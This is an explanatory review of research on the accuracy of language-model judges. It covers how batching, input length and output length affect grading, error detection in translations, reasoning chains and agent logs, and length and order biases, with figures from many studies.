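When a judge grades many items in one call, it generates each verdict with the other items and its own earlier verdicts in context. A change in its standards partway through the list can therefore alter many verdicts. Grading each item in a separate call prevents one verdict from affecting the next.

Threshold priming is one such change. In 2013, Scholer and colleagues found that people who first assessed documents of low relevance gave higher ratings to later documents. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for the same effect, using ten search queries and passages that human assessors had scored from 0 to 3.

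Each trial used two batches, one starting with passages that the assessors had scored 0 and the other with passages they had scored 3. Both batches ended with the same passages, all of which the assessors had scored 2. A judge unaffected by the opening passages would give these shared passages the same scores in both batches. The batches had four opening passages followed by four shared ones, four followed by eight, or eight followed by eight, with 20 trials per query. The table gives the average score for the shared passages across the ten queries.

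| Model | After 4 irrelevant passages | After 4 highly relevant passages | After 8 irrelevant passages | After 8 highly relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.86 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4 | 1.67 | 1.08 | 2.06 | 1.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.07 | 1.68 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.75 |

With four opening passages, all four models scored the shared passages lower after a highly relevant opening. The gap was 0.59 points for GPT-4 and between 0.39 and 0.49 for the others, on a scale that spans three points. With eight opening passages, GPT-4's gap grew to 0.77, while Llama 2 13B's shrank to 0.13 and Llama 2 70B's slightly reversed. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that anchoring might explain the reversal, with a high first score raising the scores that follow. The effect also varied by query. For a question about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation,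 GPT-4 scored the shared passages higher after a relevant opening in two of the three batch designs.

A random order would probably produce smaller shifts than an opening made up entirely of the best or worst passages. But real lists are often ordered, since search systems usually put the strongest results first and an agent may start with the answers it is most sure of. A judge affected by threshold priming would then be too strict with the weaker but acceptable entries that follow.

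The experiment compares two joint batches and has no condition where items are graded separately. It therefore shows that the surrounding items can change a verdict, but not that joint grading is less accurate on average. All four models are from 2024 or earlier, and current judges could be more or less sensitive to the surrounding items.

Factual checks leave less room for this kind of drift than relevance scores do. If the agent names a stadium in a different city from the one in the reference, the judge should mark it wrong however strict it is. Borderline cases, such as a venue's former name or a partly correct answer, depend more on the judge's strictness, which could change during a long list.

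### When comparison within a batch helps

The other items in a call can also give a judge useful information. If a scale uses labels such as "outstanding" and "meets expectations" without defining them, the judge has little basis for an absolute score, but seeing several items at least lets it compare them.

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives from 1 to 5, either one at a time or in groups of three or five. Ratings were slightly more spread out in groups. When the prompt reserved the lowest rating for the worst 20%, GPT-5-mini gave it to 0.2% of executives rated singly and 0.8% of those rated in groups of five. Average ratings were higher in groups, although the single ratings were already generous. There is no agreed correct rating for a chief executive, so the wider spread isn't evidence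 of greater accuracy.

Their second experiment had a clearer standard. GPT-5-mini wrote applications for three entry-level jobs at five set levels of quality, and a separate instance of the model rated them without knowing the levels. When it rated applications one at a time, it missed the intended level by an average of 0.72 points on the five-point scale. Rating them in groups of three made little difference, but groups of five cut the error to about 0.53. Grouping also lowered the ratings, which helped here because the one-at-a-time ratings had been too high.

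This is the clearest gain in accuracy from joint grading in these experiments, but the conditions favoured it. The same model wrote and rated the applications, and its ratings were checked against the quality level it had been told to write to, not a recruiter's opinion. The levels were relative, and the lowest meant the bottom 20% of applications. Rilke and Sliwka formed the groups at random from the full range of quality, so a typical group contained both strong and weak applications. If all five applications in a group were strong, a judge that spread its ratings across the scale would rate some of them too low.

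Comparing items is therefore most likely to help when the verdict is relative, the scale is vague, and each batch is small and varied. Checking a concert table against a reference meets few of these conditions, because the reference already supplies the standard and knowing that the venue in one row is correct normally doesn't help the judge check the next. Grading the rows together could still make the judge treat borderline venues more consistently, but the consistent treatment could be right or wrong.

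## Do judges miss more errors when they check a long text in one pass?

A judge grading a numbered list of criteria or passages has to return a verdict on each entry, so software can detect a missing verdict. A judge looking for errors in a long text reports only the errors it notices. Every sentence missing from its report counts as correct, even if the judge barely considered it, and software can't tell whether the judge overlooked a sentence or approved it.

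The best evidence on whether judges miss more errors in longer texts comes from a machine translation experiment that gave judges the same text in portions of three sizes. Studies of written reasoning and of AI agents' logs also mostly find lower accuracy on longer material, but they compare different texts, so their results are harder to interpret.

### The same translations at three lengths

*Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) used English-to-German, English-to-Spanish and Japanese-to-Chinese translations from WMT24, the 2024 round of a yearly evaluation campaign for translation systems. Human annotators had already marked the errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for highlighting each faulty stretch of text and giving it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity.

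WMT supplied the data in segments of one or a few sentences. Domhan and Zhu joined the segments back into documents, then joined the documents in random groups of five. Source and translation together averaged 103 tokens for a segment, 507 for a document and 2,713 for a group of five documents. The reference errors for each longer text were the errors that annotators had marked in its segments.

The judges, late-2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, reported significantly fewer errors when given a whole document at once than when given its segments one by one. They used an adapted form of GEMBA-MQM, a prompt for listing errors with categories and severities that includes three short worked examples.

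Longer portions also made the reports less useful for comparing translation systems. Each error lowers a system's score according to the error's severity, and the total scores determine the ranking. As the portions grew, the rankings based on GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Haiku's reports agreed with the human ranking on a smaller share of system pairs.

This is strong evidence because every judge saw the same sentences, with the same errors and the same labels, at all three lengths. The decline therefore can't be due to long documents differing from short ones in subject, difficulty or number of errors. It also means that the judges' error rates per sentence changed with length, because a judge with constant rates would report the same total number of errors however the text was divided.

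The error reports on long texts are unlikely to be shorter mainly because the extra context showed the judge that some suspicious phrases were fine. Ranking accuracy also fell, and asking about one sentence at a time, as described below, brought the judges' reports on long texts closer to the annotators' marks. The experiment doesn't show which aspect of length caused this, because the amount of text, the number of sentences to check and the length of a complete answer all grew together.

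### Answers of a familiar length

Domhan and Zhu suggest that models tend to write answers of the length they are used to writing. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens. On the English–German data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error reports averaged about 300 tokens per document when it checked the whole document at once, and about 1,000 when it checked each segment separately and the reports were joined. At 1,000 tokens per document, a full report on five documents would take about 5,000 tokens, nearly ten times the 516-token limit that almost all chat replies stayed under.

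These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, since a judge that overlooks errors for any other reason will also write a shorter report. One of Domhan and Zhu's side tests is evidence against it. Their standard prompt requires a short explanation of each error, and they also tried a version without explanations. Dropping the explanations leaves room for more errors in a report of the same length, so if judges tend toward a fixed length, accuracy should have fallen less on longer texts. Instead, GPT-4o's ranking accuracy fell more steeply. Perhaps judges tend toward a fixed number of errors rather than a fixed number of tokens, or perhaps writing explanations improves the verdicts enough to outweigh the space they take.

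*When Do Agents Help?* (2026) found a similar limit in aligning classical texts with their English translations, a task in which the output had to reproduce the entire English text. The model recovered 71.5% of the alignment when it processed each document in a single call, and about 93.5% when it worked on chunks of about 850 words. One request used all 65,536 of its allowed output tokens. Some of the gain may come from how the text was divided, because the chunk locations came from the reference alignment. The outputs were also far longer than any error report in the translation study.

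If judges miss errors because they keep to familiar answer lengths, a format that fixes the number of verdicts should prevent this. That would fit Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that 2026 judges lost little accuracy when they graded short rubrics in one call.

### Three remedies

The three examples in GEMBA-MQM each cover only a sentence or so, which could encourage the judge to write short error reports. Domhan and Zhu first tried replacing them with five examples about as long as the text the judge had to check. The number of reported errors rose only slightly on longer inputs, and ranking accuracy still fell significantly. Asking for an overall quality score alongside the errors didn't remove the effect of length either.

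In the second remedy, Focus Sentence Prompting (FSP), each call contains the full source and the full translation, followed by one sentence of the translation in a marked field. The judge reports errors in that sentence only and uses the rest as context. A program repeats the call for every sentence and combines the reports. Because the judge sees the whole document, it can catch errors that aren't apparent from one sentence alone, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. The program also doesn't need to match each translated sentence to a source sentence, which is difficult when a translator has merged or split sentences.

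FSP kept the number of reported errors fairly stable across the three lengths, most clearly for GPT-4o, and largely prevented the fall in ranking accuracy. On long texts, the judge's reported errors also overlapped more with those the annotators marked. FSP does not shorten the prompt, and in the five-document condition every call still contained all five documents, so a long input alone can't explain most of the missing errors. The amount of text that the judge had to assess and report on in one answer seems to matter more.

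*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a later study of literary translation by other researchers, uses FSP as its main quality measure because of the length effect.

FSP cannot penalise the omission of an entire sentence, because each call scores one sentence of the translation and a skipped source sentence has no counterpart there. The judge may notice the gap while checking a neighbouring sentence, but its instructions are to score only the marked one. As with separate grading of table rows, another step has to check for omissions.

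The third remedy was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated translations from WMT23: 35,472 segments, 6,530 documents and 1,305 groups of five documents. The fine-tuned judge reported a consistent number of errors at all three lengths, and its ranking accuracy stayed high. It improved even on Japanese–Chinese and English–Spanish, which were not in the training data. Because it reads the whole text in one call, it can also report a missing sentence. Domhan and Zhu prefer it to FSP where training is possible.

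The fine-tuned judge reported fewer errors on segments and documents than the other methods did, yet it ranked systems well. A longer error report therefore does not necessarily mean that a judge is more accurate. To rank systems, a judge may only need to be equally strict at every length, but a user who wants to correct the translation still needs to know what the individual errors are.

### Newer judges on translations

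All three models in this experiment date from 2024, and later models could be less affected. Two studies from October 2026 tested newer judges on the same kind of task, but neither varied the amount of text per call.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026) tested GEMBA-MQM with newer models on English–Russian translations. GPT-5.2 found 19.9% of the errors marked by expert linguists, and GPT-5.4 found 24.6%. With better instructions and carefully checked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 found 51.5% in a single call, and a slightly larger share of its reports were correct. Many of the misses reflect disagreement about what counts as an error, since another expert found only 46.8% of the marked errors. Because GEMBA-MQM misses so many errors even with recent models, the size of the length effect in Domhan and Zhu's test could depend partly on the prompt they started from.

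Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on three datasets made up mostly of long segments. On the WMT23 data, two rounds of human annotation agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.45 on major errors and 0.33 on minor ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with the humans at 0.31 to 0.43 on major errors but only 0.12 to 0.17 on minor ones. This pattern could mean that the models list the worst errors and then stop, or that they miss subtle errors in texts of any length.

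Most of the models also had difficulty detecting omissions. Agreement between human rounds was 0.36, and Gemini came close at 0.30, but the other three models scored between 0.06 and 0.15. An extra call that looks for missing sentences would therefore catch the omissions FSP misses only as well as the chosen model can detect them.

### Errors in long chains of reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges find mistakes in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average solution has 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, and human annotators marked which sections contain an error. The judge reads the whole solution and lists the faulty sections.

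GPT-4-turbo did best, with an average F1 of 40.8%. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Across the judges tested at different lengths, F1 was much lower on solutions of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000.

The two length bands contain different solutions, and models often write more when a problem is hard. F1 can also fall without any change in the judge. Suppose a judge catches 60% of faulty sections and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If three of ten sections are faulty, its expected results give an F1 of about 65%. If three of 30 are faulty, it wrongly flags more sections, and F1 drops to 48%.

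Process reward models, which are trained to score reasoning step by step, assessed the sections in this test in sequence instead of the whole solution at once. Their F1 stayed fairly stable as solutions got longer, even though harder problems and a lower share of faulty sections should have hurt them too. This gives some support to the idea that one-pass checking causes some of the decline. But the best of them reached only 29.2% overall and four of the six scored 12% or less, so they had little accuracy to lose.

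In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also detected fewer inconsistencies as software design documents got longer, with a sharp drop beyond 5,000 characters.

### Agent logs with many errors

An AI agent's log records its reasoning, tool calls and their results, and can be far longer than any document discussed so far. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 logs from agents that searched for information or fixed software. Annotators marked 841 errors in them, an average of 5.7 per log. The judge had to list every error with its location and category.

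The search logs averaged about 287,000 tokens and the software logs about 617,000, by GPT-4.1's token count. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a location accuracy of 54.6% on search logs and 23.8% on software logs. When both location and category had to be right, it scored 18.3% and 5.0%.

Accuracy was lower on longer logs by every measure. The correlation between length and location accuracy was −0.38, or −0.51 when calculated from ranks, which reduces the influence of a few extremely long logs. For category F1, the two figures were −0.30 and −0.23. These correlations are moderate, so length is only one of several things that separate easy logs from hard ones.

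The answers also had to be long. The annotators' own error lists averaged about 1,100 tokens for search logs and 1,700 for software logs, well above the length of nearly all chat replies in Domhan and Zhu's comparison. A tendency to write answers of familiar length could therefore have contributed to the failures, but input limits explain some of them more simply. The longest search log had 7.5 million tokens, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could read only about one million at once. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have no scores on the software logs because their input limits were too small.

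### Agent logs with one decisive error

Some studies ask the judge for only one error per log, so the answer stays short however long the log is. If accuracy still falls as logs get longer, the cause can't be that judges keep their answers to a familiar length.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a set of 184 logs in which a team of agents failed a task. The judge has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. It can read the whole log in one pass, read it step by step and stop at the first mistake it finds, or repeatedly split the log in two and keep the half it judges to contain the error.

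GPT-4o's exact-step accuracy fell as the logs got longer under all three methods. The logs came from one hand-built agent system and fell into five length bands, from 5–17 steps to 93–130 steps. Accuracy was close to zero in the longest band. The reported percentages correspond to 58 logs, or about a dozen per band, so the results for any single band are imprecise.

A random guess is also less likely to be right on a longer log, with a 10% chance on a log of ten steps and a 1% chance on a log of 100. The table compares GPT-4o's exact-step accuracy on the hand-built system with its accuracy on automatically generated ones, whose logs never exceed ten steps. Each figure is an average over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

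| Method | Generated systems (up to 10 steps) | Hand-built system (5 to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| One pass | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 20.3% | 6.9% |

One-pass accuracy was two thirds lower on the longer logs, but it was below chance on the short logs and about at chance on the long ones. The step-by-step judge was about as accurate as guessing on the short logs and nearly twice as accurate as guessing on the long ones. Much of the drop in raw accuracy therefore comes from the larger number of possible answers in longer logs.

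The step-by-step method also has a disadvantage on long logs because the judge has more chances to raise a false alarm before it reaches the decisive error. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it has a 92% chance of reaching an error at step 5 without a false alarm, but only a 37% chance of reaching one at step 50. Accuracy would fall steeply with length even if the judge were equally good at every step. This may be why the step-by-step method declined most with length in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

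Reading everything at once also had advantages. On the hand-built system's logs, the one-pass judge named the right agent 57% of the time, against 36% for the step-by-step judge, averaged over runs with and without access to the correct answer. The one-pass judge also came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time, although it rarely named the exact step. It sees the whole log, including what happens after the point where a step-by-step judge might stop.

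### Newer judges on agent logs

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on all 184 logs with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The judges found the exact step in 15% to 18% of logs when they checked in one pass, and in 22% to 27% when they went step by step. With the paper's own method, they found it in 49% to 53%. This method divides a long log into segments and gives the judge the detailed text of one segment with summaries of the others, then traces how information passed from step to step. Like FSP, it has the judge examine part of the log closely while keeping the rest in view. Without the division into segments, accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 44.6%.

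Even the full method did much worse on long logs. With GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps and in 17.2% of logs with 33 to 130 steps. Both figures are well above chance, but the longer logs have more wrong steps to choose from and may come from harder tasks.

Dividing the work made little difference on short logs. Deng and colleagues also used 300 text logs from Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark whose logs average 7.5 steps. One pass found the exact step where the error occurred in 68% to 72% of them, and the step-by-step method found it in 66% to 72%. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the log only if the run then failed. Inserted errors may stand out more than natural ones, so short logs may not be the only reason for the high scores.

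*Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear trend in accuracy with length when a small judge, Qwen-7B, read the automatically generated Who&When logs in one pass. The study measured length in tokens, and these logs have at most ten steps, so the number of possible answers varied little. This suggests that longer steps alone may not reduce accuracy much, although very long logs from the hand-built system were still difficult.

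*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer logs, using 1,140 failed ones that averaged 156 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step in 7.6% of logs in one pass and 5.3% going step by step, so the step-by-step method no longer had an advantage. The best method, which uses summaries of segments to choose which original steps to reread, reached 24.1%. The five other methods had scored between 30% and 36% on Who&When with the same model, but the researchers warn that the gap can't be attributed to length alone because the two sets also differ in their tasks and agents.

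People struggle with logs of this length too. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of annotators who independently marked the same log chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts settled the disagreements before the labels became final, but a careful person might also have chosen some of the judge's wrong answers.

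## Are overall quality judgements less accurate for longer outputs?

A longer report gives a judge more to weigh, even if it only has to give one overall score. Judges are less accurate on longer outputs in some datasets but not in others, and most of these comparisons can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. One experiment that kept the task the same at every length found that GPT-4o was less accurate on longer outputs. Many judges also favour longer outputs, a separate fault that can occur without any loss of accuracy on long texts.

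### A benchmark of long outputs

Most tests of LLM judges use outputs of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduced LongJudgeBench in June 2026 to test judges on much longer outputs. The benchmark has 1,944 test cases from six datasets, and the outputs average about 9,250 tokens. Human annotators, mostly experts in the subject, provided the reference judgements.

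The test covered GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, and Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode. Each judge was tested in four ways: with only an instruction, with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert's report, and with both a rubric and reference material. Average accuracy across these 32 combinations was 56.4%. Qwen3-Max with reference material was the most accurate, at 67.4%, and only 12 combinations exceeded 60%.

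Generally stronger models weren't reliably better judges. GPT-5.2 averaged 48.2% across the four settings, while the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 57.6% without thinking and 52.5% with it.

### Why 50% is not the score for guessing

The paper describes 56.4% as only slightly above a random baseline of 50%, but that baseline doesn't fit most of the datasets. In five of the six, accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that the judge puts in the same order as the human annotators. If the judge gives both outputs the same score and the annotators preferred one, the judge is counted as wrong. If the annotators never tie, a judge that scores at random and gives equal scores to 30% of pairs would be right on half of the other 70%, for an accuracy of 35%.

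A call also counts as wrong if it fails because the prompt exceeds the model's input limit or the model refuses to answer. When GPT-4o-mini ranked scientific surveys by content with a bare instruction, its accuracy was 28%. Its Kendall correlation with the expert ranking, a measure of agreement on order, was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship. A judge guessing at random with no ties would have scored about 50%. The 28% accuracy is consistent with the near-zero correlation if roughly 44% of the pairs involved ties or failed calls.

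For the sixth dataset, the judge decides whether a final answer is correct, so a judge that always answered "correct" would have an accuracy equal to the share of answers that were correct. The average of 56.4% is therefore hard to interpret by itself. It may reflect more ability than a six-point margin over guessing suggests, and a change in accuracy may only mean that the judge gave ties more or less often.

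### Accuracy from the shortest quarter to the longest

For its length analysis, the paper used the bare instruction and four of the stronger judges: Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. It sorted each dataset by output length and split it into four equal groups. For comparisons, it used the average length of the two outputs.

| Dataset | Outputs | Average tokens | Accuracy as length increases |
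|---|---|---|---|
| SurGE | Scientific surveys | 28,758 | Tends to fall |
| DeepResearch Bench | Research reports in Chinese | 18,013 | Peaks around the second quarter |
| RealDeepResearch | Research reports in Chinese and English | 10,131 | Tends to fall |
| MA | Medical reviews | 4,764 | No clear pattern |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing | 3,509 | No fall, and a rise for some judges |
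| VerifyBench | Worked solutions | 3,053 | Tends to fall |

Accuracy tended to fall both in the dataset with the longest outputs and in the one with the shortest, so absolute length doesn't explain which datasets show a decline. The paper rejects "longer is worse" as a summary of these results.

Even where accuracy falls, length may not be the cause, because each quarter contains different outputs, as in the tests on reasoning and agent logs. In SurGE, for example, the four surveys on each topic come from human authors (23,419 tokens on average), a basic retrieval system (2,156) and two more elaborate systems (42,429 and 47,028). A human survey and a basic one average about 12,800 tokens as a pair, while surveys from the two elaborate systems average about 44,700. The shortest quarter therefore consists mostly of comparisons with the basic system, and the longest mostly of comparisons between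 long surveys. If the basic surveys are easy to recognise as worse, accuracy would fall from the first quarter to the last even if the judge handled long texts as well as short ones.

The longer pairs in WritingPreferenceBench may also happen to differ more in quality, which would make them easier to judge and could hide a real decline in accuracy with length. The groups are also small. MA has only 90 distinct comparisons, or about 22 per quarter, so chance alone could move a quarter's accuracy by around ten percentage points. Failed calls may affect the results too, since the longest prompts are the most likely to exceed a model's input limit. Some of the judges' apparent errors may instead be due to wrong labels, since agreement between the annotators on DeepResearch Bench was only 68%.

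### The same tasks at eight lengths

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers to the same 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 wrote the answers. Huang and colleagues then made two copies of each answer, inserting false statements or harmful phrases into the first and correct or harmless counterparts at the same places in the second. The judge had to prefer the second copy.

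GPT-4o did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as the answers got longer. Harder instructions can't explain the drop, because every instruction appears at every length. A lower density of errors can't explain it either. Flawed copies had about one inserted error per 1,000 tokens, so longer copies gave GPT-4o more chances to notice that something was wrong.

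This is the best evidence that overall judgements can get worse with length, but it comes from one general-purpose model from 2024, GPT-4o. Length had much less effect on Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, a small reward model, which reads the text and returns only a number. The reward model almost never gives two texts exactly the same score, whereas GPT-4o often does. On the main benchmark, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time when it picked the best of several answers and 41% when it scored each one alone. Huang and colleagues attribute such gaps to tied scores, which count as wrong. If GPT-4o also scored the two copies separately in the insertion test, more ties could explain some of its decline.

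The main part of Long-form RewardBench provides weaker evidence about accuracy. Its outputs average about 3,000 tokens, and most of its labels come from models. For questions, chat, writing and answers based on retrieved documents, GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the outputs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the resulting preferences. Only the mathematics labels are based on whether the solution was correct. A judge with preferences similar to GPT-4o's will therefore look accurate. The insertion test avoids this problem because its labels follow from how the copies were made.

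### Broad coverage can hide a missed question

One case from LongJudgeBench shows how a long report can mislead a judge. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecular orientation was uncertain. The hard part was choosing the direction of the field. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and covered Gaussian's field syntax, another simulation program and other general topics, but only a few sentences dealt with the direction. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

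If a judge treats each relevant section as evidence of quality, a report can get a high score without answering the question. A list of errors might not reveal this, because every sentence could be true.

In a second case, the user asked about the implementation of Streamable HTTP, a communication method from Anthropic. Most of the 14,000-token answer was about a different Anthropic feature that also involves streaming. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. This error looks more like a gap in the judge's knowledge than an effect of length, and it could also occur with a 200-token answer.

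The researchers chose both cases as illustrations, and the gap is about 3.4 points in each. A judge that overrated every report by 3.4 points would still rank them correctly, but one that overrates padded reports more than concise ones can rank them wrongly.

### What references and rubrics changed

Giving judges reference material raised their average accuracy on LongJudgeBench from 53.3% to 58.7%, but most of the gain came from VerifyBench, where accuracy rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. VerifyBench's references contain the correct answer, so the judge only has to compare the solution's final answer with it. Excluding VerifyBench and WritingPreferenceBench, which has no references, the average rose only from 52.2% to 54.1%. An expert's report evidently helps a judge assess overall quality much less than a correct answer helps it check facts.

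Rubrics helped most on research reports, where accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.8% on DeepResearch Bench and from 41.8% to 47.9% on RealDeepResearch. Accuracy fell from 58.1% to 49.4% on the content of scientific surveys and from 51.6% to 47.6% on medical reviews.

Some of the gain on DeepResearch Bench probably comes from fewer ties. The bare instruction asks for one score from 0 to 10, so two reports can easily get the same number, while a weighted score over several criteria separates them more finely. The rubric made GPT-4o-mini pick a winner more often but didn't make it much better at picking the right one. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 69% with the rubric, but its Kendall correlation with the human ranking, which adjusts for ties, rose only from 0.23 to 0.28.

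Combining references with rubrics gave an average of 57.9%, slightly below references alone. Some of these losses may have occurred because the extra material made prompts exceed the model's input limit.

### Length preference without lower accuracy

A judge can favour the longer output in a pair without being less accurate on long outputs than on short ones, and vice versa. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of short reports and 100 pairs of long ones, and the longer report is better in half of the pairs.

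Judge A chooses correctly in all 50 pairs where the better report is the longer one, but in only 30 of the 50 where it is the shorter one. This pattern is the same for pairs of short reports and pairs of long reports. Judge B has no length preference, but its accuracy falls from 90% on the short pairs to 70% on the long pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy on short pairs | Accuracy on long pairs | Share of verdicts for the longer report |
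|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| B | 90% | 70% | 50% |

Judge A gives a system higher scores when it pads its reports. Judge B makes more errors on long reports, but the extra errors favour neither the longer nor the shorter one, so they mostly make comparisons between long reports noisier.

A judge's preference for length can also inflate its accuracy on a benchmark where the better outputs are usually longer. If the longer report is better in 80% of pairs, Judge A's accuracy rises to 92% although its behaviour hasn't changed. This could happen on Long-form RewardBench, where the preferred outputs are longer on average in every category. In the writing category, for example, they average 2,779 tokens and the rejected ones 2,090. The preferred outputs may be longer because they contain more useful detail, as Huang and colleagues argue, or because the models that labelled the pairs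 prefer length.

### Correcting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval had GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and reported how often the model won. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the best-known correction for length preference, showed how easily length could change the result. Asking the baseline model itself to be concise lowered its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 22.9%, while asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

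They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which estimates the probability of a win as

P(win) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d/s) + I).

M stands for the difference in quality between the two models, and I for how each handles the particular instruction. The middle term covers length. In it, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for the model. Because tanh levels off, extra length adds little beyond a certain point. Setting d to zero removes the middle term and gives an estimated win rate for answers of equal length.

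With this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the human-vote ranking of Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction isn't complete, though. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed a model's target length, and the model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29%.

The method corrects an average over many instructions, so it can't show which individual verdicts were wrong. It also treats any advantage associated with length as bias. That is reasonable for padded chat replies, but less so for research reports, where a longer report may contain findings the user needs.

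### Do current judges still prefer longer outputs?

Some LLM judges prefer the longer of two equally good answers, but this preference varies a lot between models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

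Soumik also cut 25 answers short, so that the longer version was better. All five models chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. This is weak evidence of good judgement for Llama and Gemini, because a preference for length would give the same result. The evidence is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4, which had leaned towards the shorter answer when the extra text was only padding.

People may also prefer longer answers, so it helps to compare judges' preferences with human ones. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of the twelve favoured the longer response more often than the annotators did.

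In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that LLM judges ranked answers 1.31 places better for each doubling in length. It compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer. Longer answers can also be better, so 1.31 places is an upper estimate of any bias toward length.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no relationship between length and verdict in 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The finding covers one benchmark and one grading prompt. The correlation could also be near zero despite a preference for longer answers if those answers were slightly worse on average. Still, the result suggests that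 LLM judges don't necessarily have a strong length preference.

Most of this evidence comes from short texts. Responses in the test by Mikhailov and colleagues averaged a few hundred words, and MT-Bench answers average about 194 tokens. None of these experiments shows how much a judge would favour a padded 12,000-token report over a 6,000-token report of the same quality.

### When the order of two outputs decides the verdict

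Swapping the order of two outputs shouldn't change which one is better, so a judge that picks the first output in both orders, or the second in both, is wrong at least once. LongJudgeBench averages its results over both orders, so a judge scores exactly 50% on the pairs where it contradicts itself. This lets us estimate its accuracy on the other pairs, assuming no ties or failed calls. The table gives these estimates for four judges on creative writing.

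| Judge | Pairs where order changed the winner | Overall accuracy | Estimated accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59.1% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge but not the most accurate, so consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave contradictory verdicts on most pairs but was right on nearly three quarters of the rest, which were probably the clearer cases. On medical reviews, the share of pairs with reversed verdicts ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B without thinking to 55.6% for GPT-5.2.

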